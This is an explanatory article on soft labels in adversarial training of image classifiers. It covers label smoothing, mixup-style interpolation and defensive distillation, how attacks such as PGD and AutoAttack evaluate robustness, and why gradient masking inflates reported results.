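# Soft labels for adversarial examples: smoothing, interpolation and distillation

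## What is a soft label, and where does it enter adversarial training?

A soft label is a training target that spreads probability over several classes instead of giving all of it to one. An image classifier computes a score, called a logit, for each class, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. Training compares those probabilities with the target. A hard (or "one-hot") label for a photograph of a cat gives cat probability 1 and every other class 0. A soft label might give cat 0.91 and split the remaining 0.09 among the other classes.

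Soft labels are common in ordinary training. Adversarial training aims to make classifiers resistant to small, deliberately harmful changes to their inputs. It does this by altering every training image, and it is not obvious that an altered image should keep the original's label with full certainty. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers on small benchmarks, especially CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 tiny photographs in ten classes. It is mostly unknown how far the results carry over to larger models or other kinds of data.

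### Adversarial examples and training against them

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly, within a set limit, so that a classifier gets it wrong. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) defines this formally. If the classifier correctly puts an image x in class c, an adversarial example for x is a valid image z, at a distance of at most ε from x, for which the classifier's highest score belongs to another class. ε is called the perturbation budget. Distance usually means the largest change to any single pixel value, and the usual budget on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, so each value on the 0–255 scale may move by up to 8.

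In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a network that classified 99.2% of handwritten test digits correctly. A one-step attack with a budget of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 cut that to 6.4%. This budget is much larger than the one used on CIFAR-10.

The standard attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It starts at the image or at a random point within the budget, computes how the loss L changes with each pixel value, moves every value one small step in the direction that raises the loss, and then pulls back any value that has left the allowed range. In symbols, with step size s and Π for the pulling back:

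x ← Π( x + s · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)) )

Adversarial training puts this attack inside the training loop. Mądry and colleagues write it as two nested problems:

minimise over the weights θ: the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over allowed perturbations δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training on the images it produces. Each step takes a batch of images, runs PGD against the current weights (seven steps of size 2 with a budget of 8, in their CIFAR-10 experiments), and updates the weights on the perturbed images. By Danskin's theorem, the gradient at the worst perturbation gives a valid direction for reducing the worst-case loss. The theorem's conditions don't quite hold for real networks, since PGD finds only approximate maxima, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily in their training runs.

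Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images that a model classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues reached 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% robust accuracy under 20 steps of PGD. Ordinary training of their wide network gave 95.2% clean accuracy, so adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 7.9 percentage points.

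Robust accuracy measured with PGD is an upper bound, because a better attack might succeed on images where PGD fails. Croce and Hein trace inflated figures to PGD's fixed step size and to the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient can vanish when a model is very confident. This is a form of gradient masking, in which misleading gradients weaken the attack and make the model look more robust than it is. Their remedy, AutoAttack, combines four attacks that need no manual tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one of them with a loss that doesn't change when the logits are rescaled. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the decision. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and instead queries the model up to 5,000 times. When they ran AutoAttack on over 50 classifiers from 35 papers, robust accuracy was lower than the published figure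 in all but two cases, and for 13 models the drop exceeded ten percentage points. They recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test and do not claim that it finds every adversarial example.

*Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) reports typical accuracies on CIFAR-10. Its baseline, a small standard network called ResNet-18, had 82.52% clean accuracy, 53.58% robust accuracy under ten-step PGD and 48.51% under AutoAttack. The paper also shows that routine training settings matter a great deal. On a larger network, raising the weight decay (a penalty on large weights) from 0.0001 to 0.0005 lifted AutoAttack accuracy from 46.43% to 52.19% and barely changed clean accuracy. A one-point gain from a new kind of label is small by comparison, and it is little evidence that the label helped unless the other settings match.

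Another complication is robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images peaks partway through adversarial training and then falls, even while robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising (Lee and Chung, 2026, *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*). The simplest fix is to stop early and keep the best checkpoint. Pang and colleagues report that, in benchmarks, early stopping alone matched the gains of almost all earlier improvements to adversarial training. A soft label that prevents the late decline may therefore greatly improve robust accuracy at the last checkpoint but add very little at the best one.

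### One formula for three kinds of label

Smoothing, interpolation and distillation all fit one template:

target = (1 − α) × hard label + α × q

Here q is a second distribution over the classes, and α, between 0 and 1, is its weight. The methods differ in where q and α come from.

In label smoothing, q is uniform, so every class gets 1/K whatever the image shows. Szegedy and colleagues introduced the method for ordinary training in *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015). With α = 0.1 on the thousand classes of ImageNet, it reduced the error rate by about 0.2 percentage points. They also interpret the formula as replacing the true label, with probability α, by a random draw from all K classes. Averaged over many draws, the resulting labels equal the smoothed label.

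In label distillation, the target q is the prediction of another model, the teacher, and the model being trained is the student. Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019), in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, write distillation as a weighted sum of two losses, one against the hard label and one against the teacher's probabilities. Because cross-entropy is linear in the target, this sum equals a single loss against the blended target, but exactly so only at temperature 1. The temperature T divides the logits before the softmax, and a higher T gives softer probabilities. Distillation often applies a higher temperature to both teacher and student, in which case the two losses no longer combine into one.

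In label interpolation, the target is a weighted average of two labels, and the weight varies from example to example. Mixup, the best-known case, blends two images pixel by pixel and blends their labels in the same ratio, so q is the other image's hard label and α is its share of the mixture. The weight can also depend on position, such as a perturbed image's distance from the original, and q can also indicate the class an attack targeted. *Addressing Neural Network Robustness with Mixup and Targeted Labeling Adversarial Training* (2020) describes a scheme of this targeted kind, which reduced clean accuracy less than adversarial training with ground-truth labels did. A comparison model with plain label smoothing did worse than the targeted version, so the paper attributes the benefit to the information in the label rather than its softness.

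This ten-class example shows how much the targets can differ. The image shows a cat, the smoothing strength is 0.1, and the teacher assigns some probability to "dog". The last row averages the teacher's label and the hard label (α = 0.5).

| Target | Cat | Dog | Each of the other eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard label | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Smoothing, α = 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Teacher alone | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.0125 |
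| Half teacher, half hard | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.00625 |

Label smoothing assigns dog and truck the same probability, while the teacher assigns dog sixteen times the probability of truck. An equal mix of the teacher's output and the one-hot label keeps that ratio and raises the probability of cat to 0.85.

Some evidence from ordinary training suggests that these ratios carry useful information. Müller and colleagues trained one teacher on handwritten digits with hard labels and dropout (which randomly switches off parts of the network during training), and its student made 0.74% errors. A second teacher, trained with label smoothing instead of dropout, was more accurate than the first (0.59% errors against 0.67%), but its student made 0.91% errors. They argue that smoothing pushes all wrong classes to the same distance, which erases the resemblances a student learns from.

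Papers define "smoothing strength" in two ways. In the template above, the uniform distribution includes the true class, so the true class gets 1 − α + α/K. In the other convention, used for example in *Learning Class Unique Features in Fine-Grained Visual Classification* (2020), the true class gets 1 − ε and the other classes share ε (here a smoothing strength, not a perturbation budget). *Regularization via Structural Label Smoothing* (Li, Dasarathy and Berisha, 2020) converts the first kind of strength to the second by multiplying it by (K − 1)/K. The difference is small for ten classes, where 0.1 becomes 0.09, but for two classes the strength halves to 0.05.

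### What the target does to the logits

Write p for the model's probabilities, t for the target and z for the logits. The cross-entropy loss is −Σ tₖ ln pₖ. Since ln pₖ equals zₖ minus ln Σ exp(zⱼ), and the targets add up to one, the loss becomes

ℓ = ln Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) − Σₖ tₖzₖ

The derivative of the first term with respect to zₖ is pₖ and that of the second is tₖ, so

∂ℓ/∂zₖ = pₖ − tₖ

The gradient on each logit is the prediction minus the target. Most of what follows about confidence comes out of this one line.

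With a hard label, the gradient on the cat logit is p − 1, where p is the model's predicted probability for cat. This gradient is negative and the gradients on the other logits are positive, so each update pushes the cat logit up and the rest down. The push weakens as p approaches 1 but never reaches zero at finite logits, so widening the gap between the cat logit and the others always lowers the loss.

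A smoothed label has a finite optimum. The gradient is zero once the prediction equals the target, and since the ratio of two softmax probabilities is the exponential of the difference between their logits, this happens at a gap of

ln( (1 − α + α/K) / (α/K) )

For K = 10 and α = 0.1, the gap is ln(0.91/0.01) = ln 91, or about 4.5. Beyond this gap, the gradient on the cat logit becomes positive, so the next update lowers the logit. For example, when the model gives cat a probability of 0.99, the gradient is 0.99 − 0.91 = +0.08. With a thousand classes and the same α, the gap is about 9.1, so α = 0.1 restrains the logits much less on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10.

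A teacher's label also gives finite optimal logit gaps, but they vary by class. In the example, the cat logit should exceed the dog logit by ln(0.70/0.20), about 1.3, and each of the other eight logits by about 4.0. For the equal mix, these gaps are about 2.1 and 4.9. The equal mix is therefore softer than label smoothing for the dog class, but harder for the other eight classes, such as truck.

Robustness depends on the size of the logit gap relative to how fast a perturbation can close it, so a smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean a weaker defence. Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019), in *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, measured both quantities on handwritten digits and found that adversarial training with hard labels already shrinks the gap. It shrinks the sensitivity of the logits to the input far more, so the model ends up more robust. Hard labels still encourage the gap to grow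 without limit, but a model that keeps misclassifying perturbed images incurs a large loss when it is overconfident, which limits the gap.

### One label for the attack, another for the update

Adversarial training is a nested problem in which the label y appears twice, in the loss that the attack raises and in the loss that the update lowers. The two labels need not be the same. *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (Hanselle, Margraf and colleagues, 2026) presents a training procedure that perturbs the input and modifies the label in separate stages, each with its own strength.

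Whether the attack uses the hard or the smoothed label can change the direction of its steps, as the gradient formula shows. Suppose it uses the smoothed label, with a target of 0.91 for the cat, and the model predicts 0.97. The coefficient on the cat logit is 0.97 − 0.91 = +0.06, so a step that raises the loss starts by making the model *more* confident in the cat class. If the model predicts exactly 0.91 and spreads the rest evenly over the other classes, the gradient is zero. With a hard label, the coefficient on the true class is always negative, so the attack always starts by pushing the cat logit down relative to the others. A soft label can therefore unintentionally weaken the training attack, but only on images where the model is at least as confident in the true class as the target.

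Several methods keep the hard label for the attack. Gowal and colleagues, in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020), generate the perturbation with the hard label and then update the model with the smoothed one. In their theoretical model of adversarial distillation, Lee and Chung use the true label to attack the student, then train the student to match, on the perturbed image, the teacher's prediction for the clean one.

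TRADES, a widely used variant of adversarial training that Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2019, adds two terms in its loss. The first is the usual cross-entropy on the clean image with the hard label, and the second is a weighted penalty on the divergence between the model's predictions for the clean and perturbed images. The attack maximises that divergence and does not use the true label. In effect, both the attack and the training update use the model's own prediction on the clean image as a soft label for the perturbed one.

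To evaluate a model, Pang and colleagues run a PGD test using the ground-truth class, regardless of the labels used in training. An image counts as correct for robust accuracy only if the true class still has the highest score.

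## Why might the original label be wrong for a perturbed image?

Adversarial training gives each perturbed image the hard label of the original without checking whether that label still fits. Dong, Liu and Shang (2021) argue in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* that the label usually fits the perturbed image less well than the original, and that this mismatch explains robust overfitting. Most remedies for robust overfitting constrain the weights or the inputs, and Li (2024) notes in *Soften to Defend* that few address the labels.

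### From a shifted distribution to label noise

The argument starts from the idea that every image x has a true label distribution, P(Y|x), which gives the probability of each class. A sharp picture of a truck might have probability 1 for truck, and a blurry picture of an animal might have 0.7 for cat and 0.3 for dog. Dong and colleagues assume that annotators make no errors on clean images, so that over many similar images the assigned labels follow the true distribution. Of a thousand images like the blurry animal, about 700 would be labeled "cat".

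The attack that turns x into x′ lowers the classifier's probability for the labelled class. If the classifier's probabilities resemble the true ones, it also lowers the true probability of that class. But x′ keeps the label assigned to x, so its label still follows the original distribution P(Y|x) rather than the perturbed image's true distribution, P(Y′|x′).

Dong and colleagues measure the gap by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions' class probabilities. They define label noise as the share of training examples whose assigned label differs from the true one, and prove that this share is at least the average total variation distance minus a sampling term. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, the sampling term is negligible, at about 0.006 with 95% confidence.

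In their example, a training set contains 1,000 identical pictures that are certainly cats. The attack lowers the true probability of cat to 0.9 and spreads the other 0.1 evenly over nine classes, about 0.011 each. The total variation distance between the original and new label distributions is ½ × (0.1 + 9 × 0.011), or 0.1. If the perturbed pictures were relabeled by sampling from their true distribution, about 900 would be labeled cat and 100 something else. Adversarial training labels all 1,000 as cat, so about 100 labels are wrong. The same reasoning applies to real training sets, where images are similar rather than identical. Because the attack perturbs every image, a shift of this size in each is equivalent to wrong labels on 10% of the whole set, or 5,000 images on CIFAR-10.

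The labels in the example are wrong in an unusual sense, because nobody could point to the hundred wrong ones. All the labels agree, and the only thing wrong with them is their certainty. With ordinary label noise, some cats are labelled "truck", and a network has to memorise the contradictions to fit them. *Double Descent in Adversarial Training* (Dong, 2021), the first version of the paper, made this distinction explicitly. It argued that flipped labels can't be the explanation, since people believe that perturbations leave the label unchanged, and that the mismatch between distributions should be measured instead. Whether such a mismatch harms a network in the way that flipped labels do is an empirical question.

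### How large must the mismatch be?

To show that the attack really does shift the true distribution, Dong and colleagues first take an ideal case in which the attacked classifier outputs the true probabilities and the attack is a single gradient step of length ε. With probability at least 1 − δ, the label noise is then at least

(ε/2) · (1 − q) · (σₘ/L) − (ε²/4) · σ_M − √( ln(2/δ) / 2N )

N is the number of training images. The data quality q is the average true probability of the assigned label on clean images. L is the fastest rate at which the true probability can change as the image changes, and σₘ and σ_M are the smallest and largest curvatures of that probability around the image. The last term is the sampling term from before.

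The first term comes from the slope of the true class probability at x, where the attack starts. At the nearest image where this probability is exactly 1, the slope is zero because the probability can't go any higher. Between that image and x, the slope grows by at least σₘ per unit of distance. The distance is at least (1 − p)/L, where p is the probability at x, because the probability falls from 1 to p at a rate of at most L. The slope at x is therefore at least σₘ(1 − p)/L. A small step changes the probability more when x is ambiguous, because the slope there is already steeper than the nearly flat slope at an unambiguous image.

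Label noise should therefore grow with both the perturbation budget ε and the ambiguity of the data. A larger ε allows the original label's probability to fall further, and a lower q makes it fall faster at the start. If q drops from 0.95 to 0.80, the first term quadruples.

The bound has weaknesses, though. It rises with ε only up to a point, after which the curvature term dominates and the bound falls even if the noise doesn't. It also requires σₘ to be positive, so the true probability must curve in every direction. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and a single direction without curvature makes σₘ zero and the bound useless. If q = 1, the first term vanishes, so the example with the thousand certain cats assumes a shift that the theorem doesn't guarantee.

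Real attacks use a trained network instead of the true probabilities. Dong and colleagues prove that an adversarially trained network approximates the true distribution with high probability on most training images, and they subtract the approximation errors from the bound. These errors also grow with ε, so the result guarantees label noise only where the attack moves the network's prediction by more than the errors. They concede that the approximation may be inaccurate for a poorly regularised network. These results give a reason to expect some mismatch but don't estimate its size on CIFAR-10.

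### Does training behave as if the labels were noisy?

If perturbed images with inherited labels amount to a noisy dataset, a network should overfit them even when no attack runs during training. Dong and colleagues tested this on 5,000 random CIFAR-10 training images. They perturbed each image once, using ten-step PGD against an already robust network, kept the original labels, and trained a new network for 1,000 passes over this fixed set. The network clearly overfitted when the perturbation budget was large, such as 16/255, but not when the images were unperturbed.

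They then replaced the adversarial perturbations with Gaussian noise, which they assume doesn't change the true label distribution. No overfitting appeared, even at a radius of 80/255, which they chose to make the test error comparable. So corrupting the images isn't enough to cause overfitting. But noise that heavy probably makes a tiny photograph harder to recognise, and by the paper's own logic that lower certainty should also count as label noise. The more obvious difference is that an adversarial perturbation systematically pushes an image towards other classes, while random noise doesn't. The clearest overfitting also appeared at twice the usual perturbation budget.

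Both dependences in the bound appeared in adversarial training, where robust overfitting weakened at small perturbation budgets and on high-quality data. To measure quality, Dong and colleagues trained ten robust networks, averaged the probability they gave to each clean image's label, and kept the top-ranked images. Those images are also the easiest, so the result fits equally well with the rival account that networks overfit by memorising hard examples.

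In ordinary training, test error sometimes falls, rises and then falls again, a pattern called epoch-wise double descent. Researchers had seen it mainly when a significant share of the labels was wrong. Robust overfitting looked different because robust test error rose and stayed high. Dong and colleagues trained for much longer than usual, with a fixed learning rate (the size of each weight update) and no weight decay. The robust test error of a relatively large network began to fall again after about 1,000 epochs, compared with the 160 epochs they used when comparing methods on CIFAR-10. For a medium-sized network, the error fell and then rose, and for a small one it only fell. The same pattern appears in ordinary training with noisy labels.

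The second descent depends on the training schedule. It appeared when the learning rate followed a cosine curve or a single long rise and fall, but not within 1,000 epochs when the rate dropped tenfold at epochs 100 and 500, perhaps because the late updates were too small. Stepwise drops are common in adversarial training, and Dong and colleagues use them when comparing methods, so most practitioners would never see a second descent. The second descent is circumstantial evidence for label noise, because it shows only that two kinds of training share a pattern, and wrong labels are the known cause in just one of them.

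Separate work shows that wrong labels especially harm robustness. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) describes a toy problem with two classes of digits, in which a network flexible enough to memorise wrong labels became more vulnerable to attack as their share increased. In another experiment with randomly assigned labels, adversarial error rose sharply, and much faster than ordinary test error. Those labels were flipped outright, though, which is a cruder fault than being too certain.

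### What do people see in perturbed images?

A more direct approach is to show perturbed images to people. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, did this with a very robust CIFAR-10 network, which reached 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack at a budget of 8/255 and failed on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 classified all 2,629 perturbed images and rated their confidence as low or high. The three people worked at their own pace over several days and afterwards classified the clean versions. On average, the three people's accuracy was 25% lower on the perturbed images than on the clean ones, and each did at least 21% worse.

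Bartoldson and colleagues call an image valid if two of the four labellers named its original class, or if one did so with high confidence. The other 727 images are invalid. Most labellers made the same mistake as the network on 39% of these, which the researchers call deceptive. The rest are ambiguous and show no clear object. The last two counts below are calculated from that percentage.

| Test images under AutoAttack | Number | Share of test set |
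|---|---|---|
| Network correct (not shown to people) | 7,371 | 73.7% |
| Network wrong, original class still recognisable | 1,902 | 19.0% |
| Network wrong, image ambiguous | about 443 | 4.4% |
| Network wrong, image deceptive | about 284 | 2.8% |

If people had classified all 7,371 remaining images correctly, their average accuracy on the attacked test set would be 90.46%. This is close to the ceiling of about 90% that the same paper predicts for networks by extrapolating from training runs of different sizes. The agreement depends on the answers of three colleagues, one attacked network and an untested assumption about almost three quarters of the images.

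The robustness of the attacked network probably affects how often the perturbed images deceive people. Bartoldson and colleagues review earlier studies in which perturbations made against ordinary networks fooled people only when they had little time to look (Elsayed and colleagues, 2018), whereas perturbations made against robust networks fooled people more easily (Gaziv and colleagues, 2023). Attacks on a typical small network, with a robust accuracy near 50%, may therefore produce fewer deceptive images than attacks on this one did. On the other hand, adversarial training attacks the model as it becomes more robust, so the perturbations could become more deceptive as training proceeds. There is almost no direct evidence from the attacks used in training. Bartoldson and colleagues show one image of a horse which, after ten steps of PGD, looks to people like a horse, a dog or something in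 between.

### Correct by stipulation

One objection is that the original label can't be wrong, because robust accuracy defines the original class as the right answer, whatever a viewer sees in the perturbed image. This definition has a practical basis. If someone tampers with a camera's image of a stop sign, the sign on the road is still a stop sign, and a car should still stop.

I think the objection succeeds for the class and fails for the certainty.

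A classifier that gives cat a probability of 0.6 passes the test, so the definition doesn't require a target of 1. The original class can also be uncertain to anyone who sees only the perturbed picture. Suppose some perturbed pictures of horses and dogs look alike, and 70% of them began as horses. Every hard label is correct, but the best prediction for each of these pictures is horse at 0.7. A network that fits each label with full certainty has memorised which pictures came from which animal.

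This reply works only if perturbed images from different classes overlap. If the perturbation budget is too small for that, an ideal classifier could always recover the original class, and a hard label's full certainty would be correct. Only human viewers and imperfect networks could then be unsure of the class.

The claim that a perturbation changes the most likely class is much stronger than the claim that it lowers certainty. Human labelling supports the stronger claim for about 3% of CIFAR-10 test images, under attacks on one exceptionally robust network. Acting on it would mean training the network to give another class the highest probability, which the benchmark would count as an error. Soft labels require only the weaker claim, as in Dong and colleagues' example, where cat keeps a probability of 0.9. The evidence for the weaker claim is broader but mostly indirect, because it comes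 from how networks overfit rather than from measured label distributions.

Even if the original label does become less certain, it is unclear which classes should receive the lost probability. Dong and colleagues spread it evenly in their example, which makes the true distribution identical to a smoothed label. But in the deceptive images that Bartoldson and colleagues print, a cat has become a bird and a horse has become a dog. For images like these, a uniformly smoothed label could take the right amount of probability from the original class and still give most of it to the wrong classes.

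## Do softened labels alone make a network robust?

The last section's argument for softening labels applied to images that an attack had already changed. In earlier work, several groups softened the labels of clean images and trained without attacks, hoping the network would still become robust. This would make training much faster than adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues calculate that 80,000 updates of adversarial training with seven-step PGD take as long as 640,000 ordinary updates. The networks trained on softened labels scored well under the usual attacks, but much of the gain disappeared under better ones.

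### Defensive distillation

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, started from the fact that attacks follow gradients. If a network's output barely changes when a pixel changes, an attack has little to follow. They tried to flatten the output with distillation, which until then had mainly served to compress large networks into small ones. In their version, called defensive distillation, the student has the same architecture as the teacher:

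1. Train a teacher on hard labels, with the softmax at a high temperature T, such as 20 or 100.
2. Record the teacher's probabilities for every training image at that temperature.
3. Train a student on the same images at the same temperature, using those probabilities as labels.
4. Set the temperature to 1 and put the student to use.

They tested it with an attack that changes a few pixels by a large amount. The goal of the attack is to get an image classified as a chosen wrong class by altering at most 112 input values. It uses the derivatives of the network's output probabilities to choose which pixels to change. They attacked each network 900 times, using 100 test images and nine wrong classes for each.

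| Distillation temperature | Attack success, handwritten digits | Attack success, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| 1 | 91% | 92.78% |
| 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

Clean accuracy changed by less than 1.4 percentage points at every temperature. Papernot and McDaniel's follow-up, *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (2016), reported that the defence also worked against the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a one-step attack that changes every pixel slightly.

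At temperature 1, distillation barely improved robustness on the digits and gave no useful improvement on CIFAR-10. The protection therefore came from the high temperature, not from the information in the teacher's labels about which classes look alike.

### How the gradients vanish

Suppose the teacher's label at T = 100 gives cat 0.91 and each of the nine other classes 0.01. To match this label, the student's cat logit must exceed each of the others by about 4.5 after division by 100, or about 450 before it. At T = 1 the softmax uses the undivided logits, so each wrong class gets a probability of about e⁻⁴⁵⁰, or 10⁻¹⁹⁵. Papernot and colleagues used 32-bit arithmetic, in which the smallest positive number is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores zero for every wrong class and exactly 1 for cat.

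The derivative of a class probability pᵢ with respect to the input x is

∂pᵢ/∂x = (1/T) · pᵢ · Σₗ pₗ · (∂zᵢ/∂x − ∂zₗ/∂x)

The term for l = i is zero because the bracket cancels. Every other term multiplies the probabilities of two different classes, at least one of which is now zero. The whole derivative is therefore zero, so an attack that relies on it has no direction to follow. The usual cross-entropy attack also fails, because its gradient with respect to each logit is the prediction minus the hard label, which is now zero.

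The measured gradients fit this account. Papernot and colleagues found that the student distilled at T = 100 had an average gradient below 10⁻⁴⁰ on 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with only 8 images without distillation. At temperature 1, a logit gap of about 92 pushes a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. At T = 100, the same gap corresponds to a label that gives the top class just 0.22, so a network trained on very soft labels can become extremely confident once the temperature drops.

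The paper's average top probability for the CIFAR-10 network, 0.11 at T = 40, is harder to reconcile with this because it would mean a gap of only about 4 at T = 1. That figure may describe a network trained at an ordinary temperature and only evaluated at 40.

Papernot and colleagues explained the small gradients differently. For fixed logits, a higher temperature makes the probabilities less sensitive to the input, and they suggested that the weights retain this low sensitivity after the temperature returns to 1. They acknowledged that the idea needed further formal analysis. It assumes fixed logits, but during training the student can make them a hundred times larger to compensate for dividing by the temperature.

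Dividing all the logits by the same positive number doesn't change which one is largest. The student therefore makes the same decision at T = 1 as at T = 100 on every image, perturbed or not, so resetting the temperature can't remove any adversarial examples. It only hides the gradient used to find them, and an attacker who knows the weights can set the temperature back to 100 and attack as usual.

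Carlini and Wagner published an attack in 2016 that broke defensive distillation (Goibert and Dohmatob, *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing*, 2019). Akhtar and Mian's survey, *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), notes that this defence can be seen as a form of gradient masking. According to *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2020), the attack minimises the size of the perturbation plus a multiple of a margin loss, which depends on the difference between the true class's logit and the highest other logit. This loss bypasses the softmax, so probabilities stuck at 0 and 1 don't block its gradient.

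### Smoothing with and without noise

Label smoothing does not require a teacher network. According to Shafahi and colleagues, Warde-Farley and Goodfellow (2016) first observed that it could improve robustness, and they used it as a low-compute replacement for defensive distillation. Shafahi and colleagues then asked whether it could also replace adversarial training.

They estimate the smallest perturbation that turns class y into class j by treating the logits as linear in the input:

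ε ≈ (z_y − z_j) / ‖∇z_y − ∇z_j‖₁

One estimate of robustness divides the logit gap by the rate at which a perturbation can close it. Label smoothing shrinks both. On handwritten digits the two effects roughly cancelled, and smoothing alone made the network slightly less robust by this estimate. Adding Gaussian noise to the training images as well made the rate shrink much more.

The table shows their results on digits at a budget of 0.3. In a white-box attack the attacker knows the network's weights and uses its gradients. In a transferred attack the attacker builds the perturbations on a different network, here one with ordinary training.

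| Training | Clean accuracy | White-box PGD, 40 steps | Transferred PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing only (α = 0.2) | 99.36% | 0.00% | 29.33% |
| Noise only | 99.23% | 11.75% | 89.71% |
| Smoothing and noise | 99.20% | 76.81% | 89.50% |
| Adversarial training | 98.8% | 93.20% | 96.81% |

Smoothing alone gave no protection against white-box PGD, even at α = 0.95. Adding it to noise seems to gain 65 points, but only when the attack uses the smoothed network's own gradients. Noise alone did just as well as the combination against transferred perturbations. One would expect this pattern if smoothing mainly made the gradients less useful to an attacker, but the transferred attack is also weaker, so it might miss a real difference between the two networks.

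On CIFAR-10, whether label smoothing with noise beats adversarial training depends on the loss the attack uses. A network with α = 0.95 and noise reached 90.70% clean accuracy and 53.93% under 20-step PGD with the cross-entropy loss, compared with 45.84% under the same attack for Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network. With a margin loss, the smoothed network fell to 40.68%, below the adversarially trained network's 46.90%.

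Shafahi and colleagues also tested logit squeezing, which leaves the labels hard and penalizes the overall size of the logits. A network that combined squeezing with noise scored 49.73% under 20 steps of PGD with the margin loss, 42.36% under 100 steps and 40.94% under 1,000. They describe the decline as slight but concede that under such long attacks the network is less robust than the adversarially trained one. They still recommend squeezing and smoothing for their speed and high clean accuracy.

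### Which wrong class should get the probability?

Goibert and Dohmatob's variants train on clean images and change how the probability taken from the true class is distributed. They use the template from the first section, with four choices for the second distribution, q′. In this example, α is 0.1, the image shows a cat, and the network currently ranks dog second and truck last.

| Variant | Definition of q′ | Label for the cat image |
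|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1/(K − 1) for every wrong class | cat 0.9, every other class 0.011 |
| Adversarial | 1 for the class with the lowest logit | cat 0.9, truck 0.1 |
| Boltzmann | exp(−zₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−zⱼ/T), over the wrong classes | cat 0.9, more for truck than for dog |
| Second-best | 1 for the most probable wrong class | cat 0.9, dog 0.1 |

The adversarial variant uses the label that gives the current network the highest loss, among all labels that assign the true class a probability of at least 1 − α. This resembles the worst-case problem in adversarial training, except that the label is varied instead of the image. The Boltzmann variant approaches the adversarial variant as its temperature falls to zero and the standard variant as the temperature grows.

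Each variant is equivalent to ordinary cross-entropy plus a penalty on the logits:

loss = cross-entropy with the hard label + α · (hard label − q′) · z

The adversarial variant penalizes the gap between the true class's logit and the lowest logit. The second-best variant penalizes the gap to the highest logit among the other classes, so training with it directly narrows the margin an attacker has to overcome.

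Goibert and Dohmatob's figures give reasons to doubt their conclusion that smoothing in general improves robustness and that the adversarial and Boltzmann variants are the best defaults. On handwritten digits, standard smoothing with α = 0.005, which barely alters the labels, raised accuracy under an iterated version of FGSM from 11.4% to 81.7% at a perturbation budget of 0.2. At a budget of 0.4, the smoothed network still scored 81.5%, while an adversarially trained one fell from 94.0% to 49.8%. A perturbation of 0.4 can turn black pixels dark grey and white ones light grey, so the smoothed network's accuracy probably held up because the attack stalled.

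Results against the Carlini-Wagner attack support this reading. The same lightly smoothed network scored 2.2%, slightly below the 2.6% of a network with no defence, while the adversarially trained network scored 44.2%. Second-best smoothing with α = 0.4 scored highest, at 47.4%, but the same variant scored at most 1.4% on a small CIFAR-10 network.

On a larger CIFAR-10 network, Boltzmann smoothing reached 23.1% accuracy under the Carlini-Wagner attack, compared with 1.5% for ordinary training. However, according to a footnote to the experiments, the attack ran for too few iterations on this network, and more iterations would have broken the network.

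### From 75% to almost zero

Fu and colleagues tested label smoothing alone by training a WideResNet, a large network, on clean CIFAR-10 images. Under a PGD attack with a budget of 8/255, the network's accuracy was 75.10% with smoothing and 0% without. Its clean accuracy was 94.74% with smoothing and 95.44% without.

They tried a range of smoothing strengths and kept an extreme one, α = 0.9, because it gave the highest accuracy under PGD. At this strength, the label gives the true class 0.19 and every other class 0.09. The formula from the first section puts the best logit gap at ln(0.19/0.09), or about 0.75. The measured logits were consistent with this, lying between roughly −0.08 and 0.7, compared with −5 to 15 for hard labels.

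They then attacked this network and an adversarially trained one in several other ways.

| Attack | Smoothed network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.74% | 86.83% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 74.83% | 51.24% |
| PGD, 20 steps, margin loss | 74.10% | 50.73% |
| MultiTargeted: 18 restarts, with different target classes | 25.02% | 50.34% |
| Carlini-Wagner, limit on total squared change | 8.49% | 42.12% |
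| PGD transferred from an ordinary network | 8.15% | 85.15% |
| APGD-CE: PGD with automatic step sizes | 6.86% | 49.35% |
| ODI: 20 restarts from deliberately varied starting points | 0.15% | 49.13% |

AutoAttack includes APGD-CE, so the full set would have left the smoothed network with 6.86% at most.

The transferred attack is especially informative because it doesn't use the smoothed network's gradients. Perturbations built for an ordinary network, within the same budget, fooled the smoothed one on most images, so PGD had failed to find adversarial examples that existed within that budget.

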